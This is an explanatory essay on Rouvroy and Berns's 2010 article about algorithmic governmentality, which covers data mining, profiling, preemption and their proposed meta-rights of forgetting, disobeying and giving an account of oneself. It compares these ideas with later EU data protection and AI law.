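# "Le nouveau pouvoir statistique" (2010) by Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns

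## What is "Le nouveau pouvoir statistique" and where did it come from?

*Le nouveau pouvoir statistique* ("The New Statistical Power") is an article in French by the legal scholar Antoinette Rouvroy and the philosopher Thomas Berns. It appeared in 2010 in issue 40 of *Multitudes*, a French journal of political and social theory, on pages 88 to 103. It was part of a dossier titled "Du contrôle à la sousveillance" ("From control to sousveillance", a coined term for watching from below). Both worked in Belgium, Rouvroy in a post from the national research fund at the University of Namur's centre for computing and law, and Berns as a teacher at the Université libre de Bruxelles and a researcher at its Perelman Centre for the philosophy of law.

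Rouvroy and Berns argue that mass data collection, data mining and profiling are instruments of a new way of governing people, and that lawyers who see them chiefly as a threat to privacy miss this. Data mining is the automated search of large databases for correlations that predict something. Profiling is inferring a person's unobserved or future traits from observed ones that match such a pattern. This way of governing is strong, they argue, because it works on what people might do and on scattered fragments of data about them, so its rules seem to come from reality itself and to harm nobody.

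Rouvroy and Berns call this new statistical power *gouvernementalité algorithmique*, or algorithmic governmentality, and use "statistical government" to mean nearly the same thing. They had used the phrase in print by 2009, but it is best known from *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (Rouvroy and Berns, 2013), which reworked the argument. The 2010 subtitle, which is harder to understand, describes control over a reality that is "normed, docile and without events" because it consists of "digital bodies". Almost every word of that description draws on Michel Foucault or Gilles Deleuze.

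### The ideas behind the subtitle

Governmentality is Foucault's word for the ways of thinking and techniques that some people use to steer the conduct of others. *Gouverner*, a short piece Rouvroy wrote for the review *Politique* (2009), describes governing as structuring the field of actions open to other people. The state has never been alone in doing this. Parents, teachers, factory owners, personnel departments and advertisers also govern, and a supermarket chain or an insurer can do so without legislation. Foucault had described several historical arts of government, including the pastor's care of a flock, reason of state, and liberalism. Rouvroy and Berns claim that algorithmic governmentality has no common measure with any of these, though they keep Foucault's premise that producing knowledge about people and exercising power over them cannot be separated.

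Rouvroy and Berns contrast algorithmic government mainly with discipline, the art of power that Foucault analysed in *Surveiller et punir* (1975). Morin-Racine retells his opening example in *Définir la société de contrôle* (2025). In the early seventeenth century, an officer recognised a good soldier by inborn traits such as broad shoulders and long arms; a century later, the army could make any peasant into a soldier by drilling him. Foucault defines a docile body as one that others can subject, use, transform and improve. Schools, barracks, factories and prisons produced such bodies, and their ideal was a person who kept up the training unsupervised. In each case, the norm comes first and the body learns to fit it. Rouvroy and Berns think algorithmic government reverses this order, so that the norm adjusts to recorded behaviour.

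The other half of the paper's vocabulary comes from Deleuze. His 1990 "Post-scriptum sur les sociétés de contrôle" announced that looser, continuous control was replacing the closed institutions Foucault had studied. Morin-Racine objects that prisons have filled since the 1970s even as asylums emptied, and that discipline and control are therefore better understood as overlapping than as successive. The same caution applies to Rouvroy and Berns, who write that power is progressively abandoning its hold on bodies and territory.

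Rouvroy and Berns take the term "dividual" from Deleuze's essay. The word "individual" originally meant something indivisible, whereas a dividual is a person split into separate data fragments. In a footnote, they quote Deleuze's example of a new medicine "without doctor or patient" that picks out potential patients and people at risk, and replaces the individual body with a coded figure. In a plainer example from Rouvroy, the same person shows up as a potential criminal, a consumer, or a keen or listless employee, depending on the context, and has no chance to rearrange these pieces into a life story. The statistical body (*corps statistique*) is the changing mass of all these traces and correlations, which stands in for living people. The term "digital bodies" in the subtitle refers to this statistical body.

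In "Le nouveau pouvoir statistique", the actual is what a person or situation is now, and the virtual is what they could become but have not yet. This sense of "virtual" has nothing to do with computer simulation. For a commuter who has caught the same train to work for ten years, being a regular passenger is actual, and quitting the job tomorrow is virtual. For Rouvroy and Berns, this potential to become otherwise gives the actual its singularity, and statistical government aims to eradicate that potential.

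Rouvroy and Berns are not always careful with the word "virtual", and at one point they list the possible, the probable and the virtual together as a single target. In *Pour une défense de l'éprouvante inopérationnalité du droit* (2011), Rouvroy distinguished the virtual from the probable more sharply. She identified Deleuze's virtual with what the sociologist Luc Boltanski calls radical uncertainty, as opposed to risk, to which one can attach a probability. On that reading, a profiling system can estimate the probable but never the virtual, for which it can at most leave less room.

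### The machines they had in mind

The article opens with computing that grows more "autonomous", biometrics that becomes "dynamic", and surroundings and video surveillance that become ever more "intelligent". It gives few particulars. Rouvroy had given them the year before, naming three research projects with European funding:

- HUMABIO combined visual, sound and physiological sensors to pick out suspicious movements and expressions for security purposes.
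- SENSATION developed tiny sensors to monitor alertness, fatigue and stress at work, at school or in the theatre.
- MIAUCE worked on video surveillance that classifies people's behaviour and preferences in advance, for security, marketing and entertainment.

She also mentioned a Microsoft patent application for sensors that would report a worker's stress, attention and motivation to an employer. This is an example of behavioural biometrics, which goes beyond the older use of biometrics to check identity and uses posture, gait, sweat or heart rate to infer what a person may be about to do. Rouvroy knew the field well because her centre at Namur took part in the MIAUCE project, which she credited with prompting her reflections.

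Ambient intelligence means rooms and buildings that use networked sensors to adapt to whoever is inside. In *Le corps statistique*, Rouvroy and Berns (2009) described systems that would adjust the light, heating and television programme, or send health reminders to a phone, while users had less and less say in defining their own needs.

Much of this did not yet exist as a working product. Rouvroy and Berns concede in the first footnote of the 2010 article that the technologies are "in part still at the prototype stage". The 2009 admission was franker ("for a good part") and appeared in the main text, along with the claim that it makes little difference to the devices' normative effect whether they work or their predictions are valid. That claim is a fair reason to study research programmes, because a funded prototype shows what somebody wants to govern. It is weaker as evidence that anybody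 was being governed this way in 2010, and the article cites no test of whether any of the devices worked. The evidence for data mining itself is stronger. The United States General Accounting Office had already reported in 2004 on its use by federal agencies, for purposes that ranged from improving services to detecting potential terrorists, and Rouvroy and Berns could point to tax authorities that kept profiles of fraudsters.

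### From the 2009 essay to the 2010 article

*Le corps statistique* is the direct source of the *Multitudes* article. It appeared in a bioethics issue of the periodical *La Pensée et les Hommes*, on pages 173 to 194 (the University of Namur's repository wrongly lists pages 273 to 277). It already contains the phrase *gouvernementalité algorithmique*, the reversal of norm and body, and the three "meta-rights", the authors' name for capacities that law presupposes without stating: forgetting, disobeying and giving an account of oneself. The 2010 article reuses whole paragraphs almost unchanged, including the definition of data mining, the description of how profiles spare institutions from assessing people one by one, most of the passage on the dividual, and the warning about a government that justifies itself by its harmlessness (*inoffensivité*), its appearance of doing nothing to anyone.

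Rouvroy published a related piece in *Politique* in October 2009. That year she and Berns also announced a related joint chapter on "the digitalisation of bodies and the docility of norms", which came out in 2010. The *Politique* piece accounts for what looks like the largest addition in the *Multitudes* article, a longer argument about time. *Le corps statistique* has only a few sentences on governing the possible instead of the actual. The *Multitudes* article discusses at length how anyone could know intentions in advance, then describes power moving from the control of territory to the control of what bodies may do. Both passages appear nearly word for word in Rouvroy's piece, so this part of the joint argument seems to be hers.

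Some small revisions make the claims stronger. The 2009 essay describes the virtual as "not yet objectively known", but in the 2010 paper it is not empirically known and by definition never can be, so more data would not eventually capture it. The 2009 essay also says that one may "perhaps" put forward the reversal of norm and body as a hypothesis. "Le nouveau pouvoir statistique" no longer presents the reversal as a hypothesis and calls it a "veritable inversion".

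Two passages do look new in 2010. The first is about bodies "without event". For Rouvroy and Berns, a living body is more than a collection of elements, because it holds together and something can happen to it. They suggest that algorithmic government leaves out this consistency. The second is the ending, where they call for political scrutiny of EU-funded research while officials and consortia are still drafting the projects.

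"Le nouveau pouvoir statistique" omits a quotation that the 2009 essay includes from William Petty, the seventeenth-century English pioneer of population statistics. Petty held that numerical knowledge of a population should give the basis for an "honest and harmless policy". The line comes from a conclusion printed under John Graunt's name, which Rouvroy and Berns think Petty very probably wrote. It shows that statistical government was being presented as harmless some three centuries before data mining. Without the quotation, readers of the 2010 paper have to take this point largely on trust.

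The *Multitudes* version also drops the section on smart environments, along with the pages on how profiling affects the person profiled. Rouvroy and Berns had argued there that a profile filters what a person sees, which makes it more relevant but gives them fewer chances to change their mind, and that each repeated choice strengthens the profile. They had named Facebook and Twitter as places where people grow attached to their own profiles. Present-day readers would probably recognise this part of the argument fastest.

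The most consequential cut from the 2009 article is a concession. Rouvroy and Berns wrote there that they did not want to rule out in advance that norms which make disobedience impossible might come to apply legitimately. They asked that society debate the question openly and that democratic guarantees govern how such norms are made; the meta-rights would "simply" open that debate. They also granted that the practices, having no fixed purpose, could serve emancipatory uses. "Le nouveau pouvoir statistique" omits both remarks and presents the same three capacities as essential to the very possibility of law. It is tighter and more combative, but readers need the 2009 article to see where Rouvroy and Berns hesitated.

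### What each author brought

Berns had just published a book, *Gouverner sans gouverner. Une archéologie politique de la statistique* (2009), whose title means "governing without governing". In an interview with Ouishare, *Govern by numbers to rule better*, he summarized the book and traced this practice to the census projects of the late Renaissance. A census served administration and informed policy, but its advocates also gave it a moral purpose, because it could examine households, where they thought there was corruption that the law could not reach. They already argued that good citizens with nothing to hide would want to be seen.

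Berns drew from this history a distinction that much of the 2010 article relies on. Law governs reality, because an authority decides how things ought to be and commands accordingly, while statistics govern *from* reality, because somebody records what people already do and lets the norm emerge from the record. Since nobody appears to be giving orders, people have little to resist, and government can spread much further. *Le corps statistique* uses Berns's formula and cites the first chapter of his book in a footnote.

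Berns later applied the idea beyond computing in *Gouverner sans fin, ou quand le réel nous gouverne*. His first two examples are ISO standards, which are voluntary and claim only to define what a product is, and the reports in which firms and research centres have to describe their own activities. Data mining is his third, and there he cites the 2010 article. Grouping these practices together is hard to reconcile with the article's opening claim that algorithmic governmentality is incommensurable with every earlier art of governing. If Berns's history is right, the algorithm intensifies a practice some four centuries old. Parts of the article support this view, describing the danger of a harmless-looking government as common to all statistical government and only sharper in the algorithmic form.

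Rouvroy came to the subject from law and genetics. Her book *Human Genes and Neoliberal Governance* (2008) examined predictive medicine, which treats the genome as a "memory of the future" and encourages healthy people to plan their lives and reproductive choices around the risks they carry. She objected that this favours genetic prediction over the social and environmental inequalities that also help explain who falls ill. The 2010 article applies the phrase "memory of the future" to the statistical body and explains the parallel in a footnote. Its first meta-right draws on her 2008 essay about the art of forgetting, and of being forgotten, in the information society.

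Rouvroy had also written on data protection, including a long study of whether European rules could cope with ambient intelligence, so the 2010 article's criticism of the privacy framing applies to a field she had worked in. When she and Berns remark that jurists are perhaps too quick to speak of privacy violations and to propose amendments to the rules, they cite the 2009 book *Reinventing Data Protection?* in a footnote. Rouvroy had contributed a chapter to it on why privacy matters for democracy.

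## How does statistical power work, according to the article?

Rouvroy and Berns start from the premise that, to shape what people can do, an institution needs some idea in advance of what they might do, such as who intends to buy something or commit a crime. In a small community, neighbours can often work this out. An airport or a tax office deals with a large, mobile and mixed population, so it cannot rely on neighbours. Nor, Rouvroy and Berns suggest, can it rely on testimony, confession or expert opinion, which no longer seem credible enough. Automated statistics offer an alternative, and they cost less than the security staff who have guarded strategic sites since September 2001.

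Rouvroy and Berns divide statistical power into collection, data mining and profiling. They admit that this order is artificial, because each activity constantly feeds the others. Separating the activities lets them ask what in each one might meet with recalcitrance, their word for people's capacity to obstruct or resist what someone does to them. They nearly always conclude that very little meets with it.

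### From stray traces to profiles

Sensors and software record what people do by default, including acts too trivial for them to notice, and storage is so cheap that nobody has to choose what to keep. Rouvroy and Berns think that public reluctance has also largely faded, because surveillance of everyone doesn't single out any individual, the services are convenient, and people who want their traces deleted have to make the effort themselves.

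In *Data Mining* (2004), the survey Rouvroy and Berns cite on federal practice, the US Congress's auditors at the GAO noted that searching commercial data for unknown terrorists had raised public and congressional concern about privacy. They described similar concern about MATRIX, a system through which five states shared criminal records, driving licence data and photographs. Such concern does not amount to refusal, but it is hard to reconcile with the article's claim that recalcitrance no longer significantly slows data collection.

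The article takes its definition of data mining almost word for word from the same auditors, who include in it the use of hidden patterns to infer rules for predicting future results. GAO asked 128 federal departments and agencies whether they used data mining, and 52 did or planned to. They reported 199 projects, of which 131 were already running and 122 used personal information. The most common purpose was improving service or performance (65 projects), compared with 24 projects for detecting fraud, waste and abuse and 14 for analysing intelligence and detecting terrorism. The figures show that data mining was widely used, often for routine purposes, but they don't measure how well it predicted results.

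Rouvroy and Berns take from *Super Crunchers* (2007), a popular book by the American law professor Ian Ayres, the observation that a simple algorithm with a lot of data predicts better than a sophisticated one with little. They find this uninteresting in itself, but use it to explain what sort of knowledge data mining produces. If prediction depends mostly on the volume of data, nobody needs a theory of why people behave as they do. Researchers in classical statistics gather data to test a hypothesis, whereas those who mine data start with unsorted data, treat almost none of it as noise, and keep whatever correlations predict something.

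Profiling uses these correlations to make predictions about people, with some margin of error. Everyone who matches a profile gets the same prediction, whatever their history. Institutions can then decide whom to admit, check or make an offer to without having to judge individuals, which is delicate and often prejudiced. Profiling also looks impartial because its categories are not familiar ones such as ethnicity. Rouvroy and Berns find it paradoxical that people might see profiling as a triumph of reason, when it depends on giving up the attempt to explain.

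In an invented example, a tax office holds 1,000,000 files, of which 20,000 (2%) are fraudulent. Its software finds that three trivial traits (a return filed after midnight, a new phone number and amounts rounded to the nearest ten euros) occur together in 5,000 files, of which 600 (12%) are fraudulent. Nobody knows why these traits are associated with fraud, but the pattern is useful because an inspector who opened 5,000 files at random would expect to find only about 100 frauds.

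The same profile also matches 4,400 honest people, so they get the same prediction. In their 2013 paper, Rouvroy and Berns argue that such people never count as failures of a system for preventing fraud or terrorism. The system works like medical screening, where the aim is to miss no real case, however many false alarms that takes. This claim seems too strong for a tax office that has to pay inspectors for 4,400 fruitless audits. It is more plausible if the office only delays refunds for everyone who matches, since the honest taxpayers then bear most of the cost.

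### Acting before anything happens

So far the tax office has only looked for fraud that has already happened. Rouvroy and Berns think the more important change is that institutions now try to govern acts that have not happened yet. Profiles help institutions arrange in advance what bodies will be able to do, if possible before people are aware of deciding anything, whereas walls and borders control where bodies are.

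They call this preemption. Rouvroy (2016), in *Le gouvernement algorithmique ou l'art de ne pas changer le monde*, defines it as making sure that something merely possible either happens for certain or cannot happen. The tax office might redesign its online form so that anyone who matches the profile cannot claim a particular deduction until an employer has confirmed it. The office then does not need to forbid or punish false claims, because the form prevents them.

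This makes it hard to prove that the new form works. Rouvroy and Berns write that such a government holds to an "avoided" reality, which it verifies only insofar as that reality does not occur. If the form works, the office sees no false claims from the people it has blocked, but it would also see none if the profile were worthless and none of them had meant to cheat. The office could tell which is true by leaving some matching taxpayers unblocked and comparing the two groups, but Rouvroy and Berns do not consider such a test.

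Preemption is also less new than the article implies. In *Rendre la révolte impossible*, Berns (2013) acknowledged that Foucault had already identified acting on the probable, and even the possible, as typical of what he called security mechanisms. On this view, data mining mostly extends the reach and detail of such action.

Preemption also does not need a whole person to act on. The tax office uses three traits, which describe only part of any taxpayer, and a correlation drawn from 5,000 files. Rouvroy and Berns therefore say that power now addresses the dividual, the person as separate data fragments. A legislator who wants people to obey has to think about their motives, and raises the penalty or the chance of getting caught. The tax office can ignore a taxpayer's motives, and whether the taxpayer is moral or even consistent from one day to the next.

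To show how far this is from discipline, Rouvroy and Berns borrow from the philosopher Brian Massumi, who described threat alerts as signals with almost no content that affect people's nerves more than their understanding. The comparison is loose, because people notice an alert, whereas most taxpayers would never learn that the profile exists.

The fragments and correlations together make up the statistical body, which Rouvroy and Berns later preferred to call the "statistical double". They suggest that it cannot undergo an event. Suppose one of the 5,000 taxpayers loses her husband. Her life now has a before and an after, but in the database a marital status and some income figures change, and she stops matching certain profiles and starts matching others. In their 2009 essay, Rouvroy and Berns had also said that neither a person's physical experience nor their own account of their life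 has any authority over what the data mean.

Rouvroy and Berns argued in 2013 that a failed prediction cannot throw the system into crisis, because it immediately becomes new data for refining the profiles. On this view, even a tax reform that made the profile useless overnight would not be an event for the statistical body. That is a fair description of the database, though perhaps not of the officials who had relied on it.

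### How the norm becomes docile

In the second year of the example, another 5,000 files match the profile, and 400 of them are fraudulent.

| | Matching files | Fraudulent | Honest | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 5,000 | 600 | 4,400 | 12% |
| Year 2 | 5,000 | 400 | 4,600 | 8% |
| Both years | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |

A fall of this size is very unlikely to be chance, but the office does not need to know whether fraudsters changed their habits or more honest people started filing at night. It pools the two years, and the prediction for anyone who matches drops from 12% to 10%. Taxpayers have changed the standard the office will apply to the next file, although nobody addressed them or even told them there was one.

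The article's central claim is that statistical power reverses discipline by adjusting the norm to people's behaviour. A disciplinary tax office would publish a model return, correct everyone who strayed from it, and keep the model unchanged however many people failed. A statistical one would record every return, regular or irregular, and use it to adjust the norm. Rouvroy and Berns call such a norm immanent, meaning that it seems to arise from recorded behaviour, and say that the statistical body tames it. Berns later turned the idea into a slogan calling for us to discipline norms instead of individuals.

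The example also shows what the reversal leaves unchanged. The estimate moved, but the meaning of "fraudulent" did not, because it comes from tax law, which a legislature still imposes from outside. Somebody also has to choose the rate above which the office delays a refund, because the data cannot determine it. The fall to 10% releases everyone who matches the profile if the cut-off is 11%, but changes nothing for them if it is 5%.

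Rouvroy and Berns had made a similar point in 2009, when they wrote that what a profiling system is meant to find out depends on its application. They added that the novelty of profiling could make people forget that where to use prediction at all is a political choice. They left this passage out of their 2010 account of profiling, so the reversal looks more complete there than it is.

The word "docile" adds to the difficulty because Rouvroy and Berns apply it to different things. In the subtitle, reality is docile. The heading above the passage on the reversal translates as "Producing the statistical bodies that make docile to norms", which leaves out who becomes docile, though people are the natural candidates. But under that heading, they write that reality disciplines the norm instead of the norm making physical bodies docile, and they refer to the docility of norms in the title of their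 related chapter.

The heading may be a slip for "make norms docile". If it is deliberate, it probably means that the norm adjusts to people first, which leaves them little to defy. When a standard follows their recorded conduct and an institution builds it into the forms and doors they use, they have no order to disobey. The subtitle makes sense in a similar way, since the only reality this government handles consists of digital bodies, which cannot resist.

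### Harmless in appearance

Statistical government uses norms that follow behaviour and so seem to do nothing to anyone. Rouvroy and Berns locate its strength in this apparent harmlessness. People supply the data through their own conduct, so institutions can always presume that they agree. Institutions deal only with fragments of people, so nobody's character appears to be under examination. Statistical government also relies on people's common sense and their concern for comfort and safety, so Rouvroy and Berns do not regard it as tyranny. They say that denouncing it as an outside power would be both unfounded and ineffective. They also do not blame people for leaving traces, and do not attribute this to naivety, laziness or a new trick by those who govern.

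Yet Rouvroy and Berns call this form of government dangerous because it seems harmless. People can object to a command or a punishment, but when an institution appears to act only on its own norms, they have no obvious occasion to object, and its hold on them can grow. That hold leaves less room for spontaneity and for what Rouvroy and Berns call the untimely, because it stops certain possibilities from becoming actual. They describe the political harm more clearly in their 2009 essay, where they warn that organising behaviour to make it predictable narrows the range of social and political change that people can think of, and may freeze social life as it is.

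In the tax example, 4,400 honest people wait longer for their refunds. Nobody accuses them of anything, and they never learn that they have anything in common. This is partly why Rouvroy and Berns think these people could not contest the delay together.

But how harmless a profile looks surely depends on what the institution does with it. Rouvroy and Berns's account of harmlessness fits a delayed refund or a targeted advertisement well. It fits police checks and control of access to places much less well, though they list both among the uses of profiling. To a traveller whom the police pull aside, the power feels thoroughly external, whatever the statistics behind it.

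### Does it matter if the objectivity is an illusion?

Critics can answer that statistical government is not rooted in reality at all. Databases contain only what somebody was able to record, and predictions can be self-fulfilling. Suppose the tax office audits every file that matches the profile and hardly any others. It will find most of the fraud among people who match because it audited so few others, and next year's data will seem to confirm the profile.

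Rouvroy and Berns concede that the recorded reality may be partial, that the prediction may be self-fulfilling, and that those who praise the efficiency of these practices may be using a standard that comes from the practices themselves. They reply that critics can always demonstrate such things, but that this will not change the fact that governing people in this way *appears* possible, as though their behaviour itself called for it.

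The reply is sound as an account of how institutions justify themselves. People can trust a number that is wrong, and officials can use it to defend their decisions for as long as people trust it. The 2009 version was careful to claim only this. Rouvroy and Berns wrote there that the question was not, "or not only", whether the supposed objectivity was false. The 2010 wording goes further. If exposing the errors changes nothing about the appearance of objectivity, people must keep believing a statistic after being shown that it is faulty. Only some people will, and the article gives no evidence either way.

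*Calculated Decisions*, a review of Ayres's book in Wilson Quarterly, retells a relevant case. In 2000 the scholar John Lott concluded from a crime database he had created that letting citizens carry concealed weapons reduces crime. His findings helped at least nine American states to pass laws permitting it. When Lott shared the data, Ayres and others found that slight changes to the equations made the effect disappear. The laws support Rouvroy and Berns, since a fragile result gained authority. But other researchers were able to show that it was fragile because they had the data. Lott was testing a hypothesis by conventional means, and a mined profile might be much harder to check. That difficulty is a reason to give outsiders access to the data, and it does not show that checking is pointless.

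Rouvroy and Berns's later work suggests that they did not think so either. Berns complained that because norms appear objective, we far too easily avoid asking whether they are valid. In 2013, Rouvroy and Berns wrote that scientific and political integrity both require distrust of correlations and their self-fulfilling effects. Rouvroy has since attacked the objectivity of data directly. If men hold most of the well-paid jobs, she argues, software that learns from this record will favour male candidates and make an old prejudice look like a fact. Her other example is a Boston phone app that detected holes in the pavement from the way users swerved around them. Residents of poor districts owned fewer smartphones, so the city repaired their pavements less. Rouvroy would have little reason to publish such examples if they made no difference to how people see these systems.

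A harder problem to answer is that Rouvroy and Berns report no case study or measurements of their own. Much of their argument concerns how this government appears to people, but they do not ask any taxpayers, travellers or officials what they believe. They also hold that the devices need not work to have their effect, so it is difficult to think of a finding that would count against the argument. One possibility would be a study showing that people readily object once they learn that an institution has profiled them.

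Berns later admitted that this account also passes too quickly over the commercial, security and political interests behind the norms. He thought it more urgent to draw attention to the norms' apparent harmlessness. In the tax example, those interests would be fairly easy to find in the choice of cut-off and in the decision to search a million files for people who had paid too little tax rather than too much.

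## Why did the authors think privacy law was not enough, and what did they propose?

In 2010, European lawyers could already use privacy and data protection law against profiling. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and lets a state interfere with it only when doing so is necessary in a democratic society and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive required anyone handling personal data to declare a legitimate purpose, collect only the data needed for it, and let people see and correct their records.

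Rouvroy and Berns do not want to abolish these rules. In 2009, they credited privacy with an "anti-totalitarian" role, because it lets people try out legal but unpopular ways of living without facing stigma. But they object that the rules protect identified individuals, while profiling can work without identifying anyone.

### A profile needs no name

Data protection law covers personal data, which is data about an identified or identifiable person. Rouvroy and Berns think it is far from clear that everything a profiler uses fits this definition. In the tax example, the pattern of late filing, new phone numbers and rounded amounts is a fact about 5,000 files and doesn't name anyone. They argue that processing such data can still affect people at least as badly as processing personal data in the usual sense.

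A right to anonymity does not solve the problem. Cross-matching anonymous records can reveal whose they are, and institutions often don't need to know who someone is anyway. The tax office's online form could withhold a deduction from anyone who shows the three traits, without looking up a name. Since adjusting people's surroundings is enough to steer them, Rouvroy and Berns conclude that demands for anonymity are partly misdirected.

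The 2009 essay adds that data protection law relies on data having a known purpose, while data miners collect first and find uses later. The law requires that a collection of data be necessary for its declared purpose, and consent or access means little unless people know what the data are for. Rouvroy and Berns describe the result as a series of dodges, in which those who govern avoid situations where the rules can apply to them.

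Neither essay mentions Article 15 of the 1995 Directive, which already gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate their creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. This was in effect a right against profiling, so legislators had seen part of the problem fifteen years earlier. It would not have satisfied Rouvroy and Berns, because it protected individuals facing a decision, and preemption may involve no identifiable decision.

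It is still unclear what counts as personal data. *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025) concerned comments that an EU authority had collected from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. The authority replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that coded data are not automatically personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people behind them, though the authority still had to tell the shareholders and creditors who would receive their comments. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État (2026), has since held that coded data count as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant, for instance because it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour.

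Data protection law might therefore not apply to a company while it learns a pattern from coded records, which is roughly the gap Rouvroy and Berns described. The gap narrows once the tax office applies the pattern to a known taxpayer, because it is then processing that person's data. The gap is widest where a system adapts to passers-by or website visitors whom nobody tries to name, but even there, current EU law treats singling a person out as one way of identifying them.

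### Capacities that law takes for granted

Rouvroy and Berns propose starting from three meta-rights: forgetting, disobeying and giving an account of oneself. They think no legal text has ever stated these rights partly because they are paradoxical. Each is a capacity to resist the law that presupposes it. Keeping a contract or an oath means something because people can forget it. A prohibition applies to people who are physically able to break it. A trial depends on the parties being able to dispute how the law classifies what they did.

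Law limits its own power by leaving these capacities intact. Rouvroy and Berns think this limit helps make law legitimate and distinguishes it from a system of domination, which leaves people no capacity to resist.

Together, the meta-rights protect what Rouvroy and Berns call an "outside" (*dehors*), a space distinct from recorded reality where people can test that reality and interrupt the way it confirms itself. For example, when the tax office's own audits seem to confirm its profile, a nurse who works night shifts can tell a judge why she files after midnight, an explanation the records do not contain. Rouvroy and Berns want lawyers to use existing individual rights to preserve such chances to challenge the records, and with them some room for minority and experimental ways of living.

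Rouvroy and Berns do not draft a law, and they leave open whom a person could sue, what the remedy would be, and which public interests could outweigh a meta-right. Comparing their proposal with later EU legislation can show which of these capacities legislators also thought worth protecting, but it is not evidence that any legislator had read the article.

### Forgetting

Once others forgot what a person had said or done, it usually became hard to find out about, so nobody needed a law to guarantee forgetting. Now that recording is the default, people have lost that protection. Rouvroy and Berns fear that institutions that can easily retrieve old records and combine them into profiles will treat a person's past behaviour as a fixed identity. This would make it harder for people to change their habits as consumers or to start again after breaking the law.

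The Court of Justice dealt with a simple case of this in *Google Spain* (2014). A Spanish man, Mario Costeja González, complained that a search for his name still led to 1998 newspaper notices about a property auction to recover his social security debts, a matter long settled. The Court held that he could require Google to remove such links from the results for his name, even if the newspaper lawfully kept its pages online. This in effect restored practical obscurity, because the notices still existed but a casual searcher would no longer come across them.

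Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 Directive in 2018, provides a broader right to erasure, also called the "right to be forgotten". The right does not apply where a body needs the data for a legal obligation or a public task, so a tax office could usually refuse. It is also more useful against an embarrassing search result than against a profile, because erasing one person's records does little to change what a system has learned from them. If one honest taxpayer had her file removed from the 5,000 in the example, the fraud rate would move from 12% to about 12.002%, and she would match the profile again the next time she filed at night.

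### Disobeying

When a preemptive system makes an unlawful act physically impossible, nobody commits it and no judge hears a case. Rouvroy and Berns argue that the gain in efficiency hides a loss. A judge who finds a law unjust makes the injustice public, which may oblige the legislature to change the law. Without such cases, nobody debates the rules and they become rigid. In 2009, Rouvroy and Berns had also defended disobedience as a way to resist abusive or totalitarian regimes. Rouvroy wrote in 2016 that preemption does away with disobedience, judgment and punishment, and makes the norms impossible to detect or discuss.

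A footnote in the 2009 essay recommends a short text on seat belts by the sociologist Bruno Latour, who describes morality as moving from people into objects. If a car will not start until the driver buckles up, a driver with an injured shoulder cannot break the rule and then explain why in court, so she has to find the manufacturer instead.

Few people would want every rule to be breakable, however. Locked cockpit doors, for example, prevent hijackings rather than leaving them to be punished afterwards. In many countries, an association can also ask a court to strike down a rule or policy that nobody has broken. The argument for leaving room to disobey is strongest where nobody knows that the rule exists, or where its injustice shows only in a particular person's circumstances.

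EU law contains no general right to be able to disobey, but the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, protects people from one kind of judgment before they act. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. This leaves considerable room for systems that also use other information. The ban also exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. It doesn't cover predictions of mere administrative errors, such as an overpaid benefit, or preserve anyone's ability to break a rule.

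Car safety offers a closer counterpart. Since July 2024, new cars in the EU must have a system that alerts drivers who exceed the speed limit, but the regulation requires that drivers be able to override it and switch it off. Drivers can therefore still speed, be fined and appeal the fine. This requirement presumably has more to do with road safety and what motorists will accept than with political theory.

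### Giving an account of oneself

The French name of the third meta-right, *droit de (se) rendre compte*, combines realising something for oneself with accounting for it to others. Rouvroy and Berns refer to the philosopher Judith Butler's *Giving an Account of Oneself* (2005). A defendant can explain why she acted as she did, plead mitigating circumstances or call the law unjust. A person flagged by a system because of a correlation has nothing comparable to answer, since the correlation contains no reasons and she isn't asked for hers. Rouvroy and Berns add that it doesn't matter whether the reasons a person gives are authentic.

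EU law has moved furthest on this point. Article 22 of the GDPR keeps and extends the earlier right against solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A contract, explicit consent or a specific law can permit such decisions. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The right to express a point of view is quite close to what Rouvroy and Berns had asked for.

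The Court of Justice has since made Article 22 harder to avoid. In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), a German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result.

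Companies can also face large fines for ignoring these rights. CNIL's *Décisions automatisées*, a notice from the French data protection authority, reports that in August 2026 its Dutch counterpart fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. The case began with a 2020 complaint about, among other things, automated temporary and permanent disconnections from the platform.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in certain significant decisions, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It was originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027, so people cannot yet rely on Article 86 as a remedy.

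All these explanations concern the institution's reasoning, whereas the third meta-right concerns the person's own. A tax office could truthfully tell the nurse that she would have received her refund on time had she filed before midnight, even though nobody knows why midnight matters. If a human official then hears about her night shifts, the official still has to decide whether a good reason for filing after midnight outweighs a 12% fraud rate, and the GDPR does not settle that.

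### Is collective challenge unthinkable?

Rouvroy later recalled that she had wanted to shift attention from data protection to more collective stakes, but the 2010 article is pessimistic about collective action. Rouvroy and Berns conclude that challenging mined profiles through collective action becomes "unthinkable" (*impensable*), even if the profiles lead to discrimination, because they match no socially familiar category, such as gender or political opinion. They add that no challenge of any kind is possible when nobody can understand the algorithms.

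SyRI was a Dutch government system that linked records from different public bodies, including tax and benefits data, to flag people who might be committing fraud. A coalition of civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued the state, and in February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but they found that the system was too opaque to verify and that the law did not fairly balance its benefits against the intrusion into private life.

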